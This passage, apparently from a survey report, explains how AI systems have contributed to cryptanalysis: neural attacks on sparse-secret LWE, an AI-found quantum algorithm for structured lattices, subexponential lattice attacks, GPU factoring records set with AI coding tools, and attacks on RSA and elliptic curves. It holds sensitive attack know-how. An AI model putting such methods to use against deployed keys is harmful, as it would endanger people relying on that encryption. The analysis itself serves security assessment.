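In 2022 Emily Wenger, Kristin Lauter and colleagues introduced SALSA, which trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on LWE equations that share one secret. The network learns to predict the noisy number on the right side of an equation from the coefficients on the left. Once its predictions are better than chance, the attacker can use them to find the secret by changing one coefficient at a time and checking whether the prediction changes. In the small example with the secret (2, 1), raising the coefficient of x by 10 raises the right-hand side by 20, but it would have no effect if x were 0. So if the prediction doesn't change, that entry of the secret is probably zero. To confirm a complete guess, the attacker puts it into the original equations, where the correct secret leaves only small errors.

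Later versions from the same group reached much larger dimensions:

| Version | Year | Largest dimension | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 2022 | 128 | zeros and at most 4 ones |
| PICANTE | 2023 | 350 | zeros and up to 60 ones |
| VERDE | 2023 | 512 | mostly zeros; other entries may be negative or larger than 1 |
| FRESCA | 2024 | 1,024 | mostly zeros, the rest ones |

The original SALSA needed millions of equations, far more than a public key supplies. PICANTE needs only four per unknown. It picks subsets of these equations and uses lattice reduction, the standard tool of conventional attacks, to combine them into millions of new equations with smaller coefficients. The network then trains on the new equations.

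All four versions depend on sparse secrets, which are mostly zeros. When few entries are nonzero and the coefficients are small, the sum on the left seldom wraps around the modulus, and the network has to learn little more than addition. With a dense secret, the sum wraps around many times, and the right-hand side looks random to the network. The attacks on the largest dimensions in the table also used moduli much larger than ML-KEM's 3,329, which makes LWE easier because the noise is smaller relative to the modulus.

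The group then compared its attacks with conventional ones on more realistic parameters, testing four attacks in all. Lauter (2024), in *LWE Attack Benchmarking*, invited subscribers to NIST's mailing list to add to the results. One test used the dimensions and modulus of Kyber512 but with very sparse secrets. SALSA and another of the group's attacks, Cool & Cruel, recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours. A conventional short-vector attack, the kind behind the core-SVP estimates, recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. A meet-in-the-middle attack finished in under an hour, but it worked only on secrets with at most four non-zero entries, and it only distinguished LWE equations from random ones without finding the secret.

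This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because Cool & Cruel does not use one. Lattice reduction shrinks some coefficients and leaves others large. Cool & Cruel tries likely values for the parts of the secret that correspond to the large coefficients, then finds the rest with simple statistics. Since it did about as well as SALSA, much of both attacks' success probably comes from the lattice reduction they share.

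The short-vector attack in the test also made no use of sparsity, although a conventional attacker easily could. One way is to guess that 256 of the 512 positions are all zero and delete them, which halves the problem's size. With 11 non-zero entries, the guess is right about once in 2,300 tries.

Secrets in real ML-KEM keys are not this sparse. The standard draws each entry of an ML-KEM-512 secret from the range −3 to 3, and on average 352 of the 512 entries are non-zero. Key generation would produce a secret with 11 or fewer non-zero entries about once in 2^773 keys. SALSA's results are mainly a warning to designers of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, some of whom have considered using sparse secrets to make it faster.

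The benchmark paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2025. That year the group also released TAPAS, a set of ready-made training data, because producing such data by lattice reduction takes more computing time and expertise than most AI researchers have. The group later recovered somewhat denser secrets by training on more data and repeating examples. Progress has been steady, but the problem is still far easier than recovering an ML-KEM key.

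### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Anthropic's four papers of November 30, 2026 came from an internal research version of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured forms of LWE. Both forms replace single numbers with polynomials, so one short polynomial represents a patterned block of the public matrix.

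The size of a Module-LWE problem depends on its degree, which is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and its rank, which is the number of polynomials in the secret. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that Module-LWE becomes Ring-LWE at rank 1 and ordinary, unstructured LWE at degree 1. ML-KEM has degree 256 at every security level, and its rank is 2, 3 or 4.

Anthropic's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time as the degree grows. A polynomial running time is a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n³. In a quasi-polynomial running time, such as n^(log n), the power grows with n, but only logarithmically. For large n, a quasi-polynomial algorithm is slower than any polynomial one but far faster than one with an exponential running time such as 2^n. The table compares 2^n with a quasi-polynomial running time of n^(16 log₂ n). The 16 is invented, chosen only to put the running time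 at degree 256 above 2^1000.

| Degree n | Exponential cost | Quasi-polynomial cost |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,304 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^4,096 |

In this example, the new method begins to outperform the old one at a degree of nearly 2,000, where neither is feasible. Computer scientists call such a method a galactic algorithm because it outperforms the alternatives only on problems too large for anyone to solve.

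The advantage also depends on how designers strengthen a scheme. If they raised the degree and kept the rank fixed, quantum security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA raise the rank instead, so the quasi-polynomial growth does not apply to them. A reduction by Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo illustrates the difference by converting Module-LWE of rank k and modulus q to Ring-LWE with modulus q^k. For ML-KEM-1024, it would raise the modulus from 3,329 to about 120 trillion and leave the degree at 256.

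Some other lattice systems do scale by increasing the polynomial degree. Homomorphic encryption, for example, commonly uses Ring-LWE with degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands. The Block reports that after the release, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for alternative foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

Cryptographers already had doubts about rank 1. Daniel J. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog that attacks have damaged ideal lattices, the rank-1 case, so badly that no expert would now recommend relying on them. Those attacks exploit multiplication within the ring, and Bambury, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Adelic reduction of module lattices*, note that the techniques do not seem to carry over directly to rank 2 or more. They add that structured lattices have resisted thirty years of attempts to exploit their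 algebra. Anthropic's algorithm covers some Module-LWE variants as well as Ring-LWE, so in theory a higher rank no longer rules out this kind of speed-up, but the standards' small, fixed degree protects them from it.

### The reviewers' verdict

IT之家's *松口气* (2026) lists the 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), who include several of the best-known lattice specialists, such as Chris Peikert, Daniele Micciancio and Vadim Lyubashevsky. Lyubashevsky helped design both Kyber and Dilithium, so the group includes people with a stake in the standards as well as the expertise to judge them. Anthropic showed its results to several members on November 16, two weeks before publication.

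The group's finding that 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough for ML-KEM-512 also applies to ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the signature standard. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118. News reports gave the 2^1000 figure in different forms. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the work required as a number of at least 302 digits, which is the length of 2^1000 written out. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) applies the figure to the number of qubits in the machine, but the group was counting the operations it would perform.

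Cloudflare's researchers concluded in their own analysis, published on December 1, that the method would require quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists, according to MeriTalk. *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports their finding that, at the key sizes in use, the new attack would be far slower than older ones and would need more resources than the galaxy contains. Thoughtworks adds that any machine able to run it could easily break RSA and elliptic curves.

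The CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, and considers the key question to be whether they could ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. To beat the older quantum estimate of 2^107 for ML-KEM-512, someone would have to halve the new algorithm's exponent at least four times, from more than 1,000 to 500, 250, 125 and then about 62. Improvements to lattice sieves cut their exponent by 30% between 2008 and 2016, and closing this gap would take more than six cuts of that size.

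That history may be a poor guide. Sieving was already practical at small sizes when researchers began to refine it, whereas first versions of theoretical algorithms are often wasteful. But by the proven estimate, the attack on HAWK removed only 42 bits from HAWK-512, which was enough to end that scheme's candidacy, while almost 900 bits would have to be removed here.

The result is more impressive as evidence of what AI can do in mathematics. The attack on HAWK mostly combined tools that HAWK's designers had published, but a researcher who reviewed the lattice algorithm told NPR that it came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Thoughtworks writes that AI appears to have helped connect previously separate areas of mathematics.

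### Unstructured lattices and the proofs in Lean

According to MeriTalk, Anthropic's other three papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. According to IT-Administrator, the CIRG judged that some of these results strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured lattices.

Links of this kind can support a scheme without proving it secure. If any method of breaking the scheme would also solve an older problem, then every failed attempt to solve that problem is evidence that the scheme is secure. Someone may yet solve the older problem, and the scheme would then lose this support.

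Anthropic also reported finding no better way to attack the main lattice schemes with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough it was. The CIRG therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which schemes resisted attack and how much effort they put into each attempt. It also asked NIST to standardise public-key schemes with more varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

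Giving up structure makes a scheme much less efficient. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme for key exchange, sends about 31,000 bytes at a security level comparable to that of ML-KEM-768, which sends 2,272. NPR's report describes the switch as a relatively simple change that would protect against the new attack. The change is mathematically simple, but every connection would carry nearly fourteen times as much key-exchange data.

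Anthropic published formal versions of the papers' main claims in Lean 4, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. A computer has therefore checked every step from the stated assumptions to those claims. Findings like this are otherwise hard to check because the machines they target do not exist, as Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits noted, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

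A proof in Lean establishes that a theorem is true, but not what the theorem means for a deployed scheme. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, warns that a formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it. The theorem here describes how the resources needed for the attack grow with the degree, and the CIRG had to work out separately what the attack would require at degree 256.

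The block size that a conventional attack needs is the relevant number for forecasting a practical break. None of the four papers lowers it for ML-KEM or ML-DSA, so they provide no value for the dimension-collapse fraction, which measures such reductions in one scenario model.

### Slightly faster attacks without a quantum computer

The CIRG's assessment also mentions recent attacks that use ordinary computers against structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, and run in slightly subexponential time. This means that the bits of security against them grow more slowly than the lattice's dimension, though the difference can be tiny.

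Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, reached a running time of this kind by another route, without using OpenAI's refutation. Their algorithms cover growing versions of all seven lattice candidates from the third round of NIST's competition, including Kyber and Dilithium. For these two the expected running time is

2^( (1/2 + o(1)) × n / ln ln n )

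where n is the number of unknowns in the secret.

The attack exploits the small numbers that lattice schemes use for secrets and noise. It guesses one entry of the secret at a time. Right and wrong guesses lead to vectors whose squared lengths differ by a whole number, so there is always a definite gap to detect. To measure the gap, the attacker needs a huge list of vectors with carefully controlled randomness. The attack builds this list in rounds, pairing vectors so that some of their coordinates cancel. Almost all the computation goes into building the list, but the attacker needs to build it only once because the same list identifies every entry of the secret.

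"Slightly" is the right word because the double logarithm in the formula grows slowly. ln ln n is 1.83 at n = 512 and only 2.63 at a million unknowns, so the exponent per unknown falls by less than a third over that range. The next table sets the o(1) term to zero and compares the result with the core-SVP estimate for the best conventional attack.

| Scheme | Unknowns | Formula with o(1) = 0 | Core-SVP, ordinary |
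|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 2^140 | 2^118 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 2^203 | 2^182 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 2^264 | 2^256 |

The formula does not estimate the work needed to break real keys, even though the columns look close. If the o(1) term were 0.1 instead of zero at 512 unknowns, the first figure would rise from 2^140 to 2^168. The attack also needs about as much memory as time, which is far more memory than a sieve needs. Gao and colleagues state that their results do not show any loss of security for the parameters now in use.

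AI did part of this work too. Gao and colleagues supplied ideas and approaches, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra proposed further ideas and candidate derivations, and the researchers then checked and revised the manuscript. The work also builds on human research dating back to 2015, when Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed a subexponential attack on LWE with small noise. Three years later, other cryptographers found a gap in the argument that the attack needed only a modest number of equations. In *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, Lin and Vasudevan (2026) have since proved that a variant of the attack works with only slightly more equations than unknowns, and with even fewer equations if the secret's entries are also small. Their proof covers LWE without algebraic structure, whereas Gao and colleagues extend the attack to structured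 schemes and to the exact number of equations in a public key.

FrodoKEM is among the seven families that Gao and colleagues attack, although its lattices have no algebraic structure. Switching to unstructured lattices would avoid Anthropic's quantum algorithm but not this attack, which relies on small secrets and noise rather than symmetry. Making them larger would defend against the attack but would also make keys and messages bigger and decryption less reliable.

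### The shortage of quantum samples

Another possible quantum attack on lattices would work by solving the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many samples, each an equal superposition of two values, x and x + s. The secret s is the same in every sample, while x is random and unknown. Measuring a sample destroys it and yields either x or x + s, which on its own is a random number. An algorithm therefore has to combine many samples before it measures anything.

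Two decades ago, Oded Regev showed how to convert lattice problems, and therefore LWE, into the dihedral coset problem. A polynomial-time solution to that problem would break lattice cryptography. However, the conversion produces only a polynomial number of clean samples, and the best general algorithm, by Greg Kuperberg, needs far more.

In July 2026, in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, Aparna Gupte of MIT obtained a faster algorithm for a version of the problem in which s is a list of numbers that wrap around at a modulus q. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, 2026) describes how the algorithm removes the prime factors of q one at a time. For each factor, it combines samples so that unwanted terms cancel, which leaves the same problem with a smaller modulus. Gupte obtained a further improvement in a conversation with GPT-6 Astra in September,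 and checked and simplified the algorithm with help from several models.

The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time if all the prime factors of the modulus q are small. ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is prime, so its only prime factor is 3,329. If the unknown constants in the running-time formula are set to one, the number of steps for 512 unknowns is 2 to a power of more than a billion.

Even a scheme whose modulus suited the algorithm better would be safe from it in its current form, because the algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many samples and the conversion from LWE provides only polynomially many. At about the same time, Boucher, Fouque and Shen (2026), in *Cyclotomic Cosets*, used different techniques to find a similar algorithm for moduli that are powers of a single prime, and it also needs more samples than the conversion provides. Attacking LWE this way would require either an algorithm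 that needs fewer samples or a conversion that provides more.

### How experts test a supposed lattice break

Claims to have broken lattice cryptography are fairly common, and three recent ones failed within days. On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved LWE in polynomial time when the noise is small enough relative to the modulus. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, guessed that only a few cryptographers could understand every detail of the 63-page paper. The algorithm would have broken nearly all lattice-based homomorphic encryption. It did not apply to Kyber, which uses too much noise, but it would have brought an attack on Kyber much closer.

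Readers checked Chen's algorithm by following the quantum state through each step. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found that the ninth step did not work. Eight days after posting the paper, Chen added a note saying there was no known way to repair it. The earlier steps contained new ideas, so only a line-by-line reading could expose the problem.

A quicker test is to check whether the quantity an attack computes depends on the secret. On May 17, 2026, Ming-Xing Luo submitted *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)*, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum attack on ML-KEM. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, pointed out that the attack's target, a determinant calculated from the public matrix, is the same for every secret. For example, in the toy equations 34x + 71y ≈ 43 and 58x + 12y ≈ 30, taken modulo 97, the determinant of the four coefficients is 73 whether the secret (x,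 y) is (2, 1) or anything else, so computing it doesn't help an attacker find the secret.

Thomas Espitau, another lattice cryptographer, found a second flaw in Luo's algorithm. It returns a single polynomial, but a solution to the underlying lattice problem consists of several. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) recorded both objections by May 25, eight days after the submission. Finding the flaws did not require a quantum computer or a full check of the proof.

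Daniel Simon's claim to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem was harder to dismiss because he had invented one of the algorithms that led to Shor's. Simon, who works at Amazon Web Services, submitted a draft on August 3, 2026, and it became public on August 6. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that by August 9 Apon was questioning several of the lemmas, the third in particular, and that by August 15 there was a refutation with a proof in Lean.

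Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem, and they knew of no repair that would get around their theorem. Its author therefore has to change the algorithm itself, whereas a gap in the argument might have been filled, as happened with Kirchner and Fouque's attack. Simon added a response to his paper on October 7 and posted a revised version the next day. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

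## AI and factoring or elliptic curves on ordinary computers

A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break both RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, but AI might help someone break them on ordinary computers first. In September 2026, AI coding tools helped set two factoring records within three weeks, both by running a known algorithm faster. Speedups of that kind cannot break RSA-2048. A new algorithm could, but the ones AI has found so far are useful only for numbers far larger than any real key.

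### The stages of the number field sieve

Modern factoring methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number being factored. If N is 1,649, the square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32 and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. N therefore divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, so 1,649 factors as 17 × 97.

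The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. The square of 42 leaves 115, which is 5 × 23 and is useless unless another remainder is also divisible by 23. Mathematicians call numbers with only small prime factors smooth. Smooth numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and the number field sieve is faster than older methods because it tests much smaller numbers.

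The sieve begins with polynomial selection, a search for a polynomial that keeps the numbers to be tested small. The sieving stage then runs through a vast range of candidates and keeps those that yield smooth numbers, each of which is recorded as a relation. Filtering removes duplicates and relations with a prime that no other relation shares. Linear algebra then finds a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that their product is a square. The last stage computes square roots and a greatest common divisor, as in the example.

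Polynomial selection and sieving split into millions of independent jobs, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs). Linear algebra is harder to spread across machines because each step depends on the result of the one before. The other two stages take comparatively little computation.

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on September 3, 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives the computing time for the three expensive stages:

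| Stage | GPU-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 643 | 13% |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 77% |
| Linear algebra | 467 | 9% |

The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, and the resulting matrix had 656 million rows. Lu put the cost at about $414,000. Scientific American first reported that the record was apparently set without AI, but Lu's technical account describes how Cognition's coding agents, called Devin, helped to write and tune the GPU code and organise the runs. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work, and stresses that the mathematics was not new. Further gains in sieving alone could have cut the total GPU time by a factor of at most 4.4, because the other stages took 1,110 GPU-days.

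### RSA-896

Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer and co-author of the attack on HAWK, broke Lu's record 16 days later by factoring RSA-896. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a paper on running an older sieve on GPUs, summarises Weis's own account. Weis used Claude to make a GPU version of CADO-NFS, the open-source sieve software that Lu had also adapted. The computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, using up to 2,048 GPUs at a time and about 1,100 on average. Weis did not disclose how much of the computation each stage took.

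RSA-896 needs 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, according to the formula for the amount of computation the sieve requires. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, and different chips or better code could explain the gap between 2.2 and 2.6. The second record therefore shows no sign of an algorithmic advance over the first.

Before 2026 the factoring record had stood at 829 bits for six years. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* reports that this computation took about 2,700 CPU-years. People had also been finding savings of this kind without AI. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reports that better algorithms allowed the 795-bit record of 2019 to be set with much less computing than earlier records had suggested.

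### From 896 bits to 2,048

The formula gives about 2^82 operations for an 896-bit number and 2^117 for a 2,048-bit one, or about 35 billion times as many. Scaling Weis's 30 GPU-years by that factor suggests that RSA-2048 would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. At Lu's prices that would cost about $30 quadrillion, more than 200 times the world's annual economic output.

This comparison assumes that the unknown o(1) term in the formula is the same at both sizes. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security, and standards bodies rate RSA-2048 at about 112. That gap of 38 bits is close to the 36 given by the formula. Weis also said that the RSA-896 result does not affect RSA-2048, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026).

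Better engineering divides the work by a constant factor, and each tenfold speed-up removes only 3.3 bits of security. The table applies such speed-ups to RSA-2048 and assumes a billion machines, each doing a billion operations a second.

| Speed-up of the sieve | Operations left | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^117 | 5 billion years |
| 10 times | 2^114 | 500 million years |
| 1,000 times | 2^107 | 5 million years |
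| 1 million times | 2^97 | 5,000 years |

Old 1,024-bit keys are much more exposed. By the formula, factoring one takes only about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That would mean about 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's prices, if the linear algebra scales as well as the sieving. An attacker who wants many such keys could pay less for each. According to iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria, found a way to factor keys in batches that makes each further 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor than with earlier techniques.

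### What a better exponent would do

The sieve's cost depends mainly on the exponent 1/3 on ln N. Consider a hypothetical algorithm with the same constant, 1.923, but an exponent of 1/4. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Its cost would be

exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/4) × (ln ln N)^(3/4) )

For a 2,048-bit N, the two powers are 6.14 and 4.42, and their product is 27.1. Multiplying by 1.923 gives 52.2, and e^52.2 is about 2^75. The change of exponent would reduce the work by a factor of about 2^42, which is more than a trillion. RSA-2048 would then take about a hundredth of the work that the sieve needs for RSA-896, and many organisations could break it in practice.

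The constant matters too. If the hypothetical algorithm had a constant of 3 instead of 1.923, it would need 2^117 operations at 2,048 bits, as many as the sieve.

A result from November 2026 shows how large that constant can be. Google's Cogentic, a system of AI agents built on Gemini 4, proved a new upper limit on the time needed to factor any number. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that people supplied only the initial prompt. Cogentic's limit has an exponent of 1/3 and a constant of 105, compared with 1/2 and 1 in the best previous proven limit, which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance published in 1992. The sieve already achieves an exponent of 1/3 in practice, but its running time rests on unproven assumptions.

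For a 2,048-bit number, the old limit is about 2^146 operations and the new one is about 2^6,400. Ignoring smaller terms, the new limit becomes lower only once numbers reach about 60 trillion bits. The proof settles a theoretical question that had been open for 34 years, but it does not make factoring any faster at the sizes used in practice.

A polynomial-time factoring algorithm might still be too slow to use in practice. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of one that takes n^10 steps to factor an n-bit number. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need 41 million years to factor an RSA-2048 number this way. Rumours that an AI company had found a polynomial-time algorithm spread in November 2026, partly through a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it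 as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

In 2013 Antoine Joux lowered the exponent in the running time from 1/3 to 1/4 for a problem closely related to factoring, discrete logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic. Within months, he and three colleagues had a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Their method exploits structure that RSA numbers lack. A similar improvement for RSA would require finding relations among still smaller numbers, or a method that does not need smooth numbers at all. Training a neural network to output the factors directly has not provided such a method. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) reports effective approximations only at small sizes.

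### Attacks on RSA that avoid factoring

In September 2026 researchers at UC San Diego and Inria published an attack that can decrypt textbook RSA messages without factoring the key. Textbook RSA omits the padding that most systems add to a message. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attacker first sends billions of chosen numbers to a device that holds the secret key, then uses the answers to decrypt other messages. For 2,048-bit keys, this lowers the work from 2^112 to 2^90 operations. Website certificates are safe from this attack because they use padding, but some privacy services and hardware security modules use the textbook version. The attack's software is far from optimised, and AI tools might speed it up.

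Google DeepMind's agents found a related weakness in padded signatures. Padding normally stops forgeries by adding fixed data to whatever the owner signs. The agents showed that this protection disappears if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. According to iXBT, the new attack on 1,024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one and needs less than a thousandth of the computing power required to factor the key. It does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. Still, these attacks are a reason not to judge RSA's security only by how hard factoring is.

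### Elliptic curves and the square root

On an elliptic curve, adding points plays the role of multiplying numbers. The public key is a point Q = sP, where P is a public point and s is the secret. An attacker can compute combinations such as 3P + 8Q until two of them give the same point. If 3P + 8Q = 45P + 2Q, then 6Q = 42P, so s is 7.

On a curve with a million points, the first such coincidence takes about a thousand tries, roughly the square root of the number of points, because the number of pairs of tries grows much faster than the number of tries. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. A method called Pollard's rho finds the coincidence with very little memory. The figure of 2^128 operations for 256-bit curves, such as the widely used P-256, comes from this square root. For the larger P-384, ecdlp.live's *How fast can you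 break an elliptic curve?* lists 2^192.

In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no algorithm limited to adding and comparing points can do substantially better. This limit applies to AI as much as to people, but not to algorithms that exploit the equation of the curve.

For discrete logarithms of ordinary numbers, such an algorithm exists. Because 40 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, its logarithm is three times the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 5. An attacker who collects enough of these relations can solve for the logarithms of all the small primes, much as the sieve factors numbers. This method is called index calculus. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that nobody knows a version that works for elliptic curves in general. Points on a curve do not break down into small primes, so a version for curves would need a small set of special points and a fast way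 to write almost any other point as a sum of a few of them.

Such a discovery could do more damage than an equal advance in factoring, because elliptic-curve keys are so short. If the sieve's formula applied to a 256-bit curve, breaking a key would take only about 2^47 operations, or a little over a day on one machine doing a billion operations a second.

AI has contributed indirectly to one new algorithm for elliptic curves. In October 2026 researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, built on the AI refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* gives its running time for a b-bit curve as

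2^( O( b / (log b)^(1/4) ) )

The O in the formula hides an unknown constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the formula gives 2^152 steps for a 256-bit curve, which is worse than Pollard's rho. An algorithm with that running time would beat rho only on curves above 65,536 bits, and the true crossover could be much higher. One of the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis was Anthropic's algorithm for logic problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that it and a broad class of variants gain nothing below about 2^6000 variables. Warnings in December 2026 led to speculation about a more serious weakness in P-256, but int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) acknowledges that no public paper explains one.

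### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These hypotheses describe how evenly prime numbers are spread. Factoring a number N that is the product of two primes requires finding those particular primes, and knowing how primes are spread overall does not reveal which ones divide N.

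Even before the proof, programmers could assume that the hypothesis was true and run algorithms that relied on it. The proof can guarantee how such an algorithm performs, but it doesn't change how long the algorithm takes to run.

Mathematicians could prove the running time of a factoring algorithm by Schnorr, Seysen and Lenstra only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A 1992 result by Lenstra and Pomerance, which *Integer factorization* also describes, removed that assumption. The running-time estimate for the number field sieve relies on a different assumption, that the numbers it tests are smooth about as often as random numbers of similar size. The generalized Riemann hypothesis does not imply this.

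Smooth numbers also connect the Riemann hypothesis to discrete logarithms. An eavesdropper on a Diffie–Hellman exchange needs only the shared value g^(rs), which might be easier to compute than the secret s. *A Little Advice Suffices* (2026), whose proof was found with Claude's help, shows that anyone who could compute the shared value efficiently could also find s efficiently, given a short hint that depends on the size of the group. An earlier theorem of this kind assumed the Riemann hypothesis and used a method that took much longer than polynomial time. Both theorems relate the difficulty of the two problems, but neither makes either problem easier to solve.

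The methods in the Riemann proof might still help with factoring. It is too early to know, because the original proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Kommersant's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* reports that mathematicians have started a project to turn it into text people can understand.

### How much decades of failure count for

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, predicts that no attack on a classical computer will break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes used in practice, according to Freedom Bunker. The best argument for this view is the historical record, since RSA dates from 1977 and the exponent in the running time of the best general factoring algorithms has stayed at 1/3 for more than 30 years.

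*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* makes the stronger claim that breaking RSA would require a breakthrough on the order of proving P = NP. This overstates the obstacle. Most experts doubt that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P and NP are different. The article also treats recovering an RSA message as equivalent to factoring, though nobody has proved that it is. It acknowledges that a mathematical discovery could prove it wrong.

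But AI has now settled several problems of similar age or older. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, confirmed what most mathematicians already believed, whereas a fast factoring algorithm would contradict expectations. The closer precedent is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published results depended on it. Its refutation shows that experts can share a mistaken belief about how hard a problem is.

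However, the algorithm behind that refutation is not useful at any size a computer could handle, nor is Google's factoring proof. The large savings at realistic key sizes were in attacks on HAWK, which was only four years old. Decades of failure are therefore still good evidence against a sudden practical break of RSA-2048, though weaker than before 2026, and even weaker evidence against another purely asymptotic surprise.

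A major advance would be easy to demonstrate on smaller numbers. The hypothetical algorithm with exponent 1/4 would factor RSA-896 in about 2^56 operations instead of 2^82. Thirty machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would finish in under a month.

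## How AI could reduce the quantum computer an attack needs

Shor's algorithm could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer. AI could therefore bring the break forward without finding a new attack, by helping researchers design a smaller machine that can run the algorithm. Since 2019 the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen from 20 million to about 11,000, although the smallest machine would take more than a century to break a key. Researchers made the first twentyfold reduction by hand, but in 2026 AI systems helped design both error-correcting codes and quantum circuits.

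### From a circuit to a machine

A resource estimate starts with the circuit, the list of operations that the algorithm performs on its logical qubits. Researchers measure a circuit's size in logical qubits and its length in Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and on an error-corrected machine it takes far more resources than simpler gates. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google published a circuit for RSA-2048. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts that circuit's requirements at 1,435 logical qubits and 6.4 billion Toffolis, spread over nine runs.

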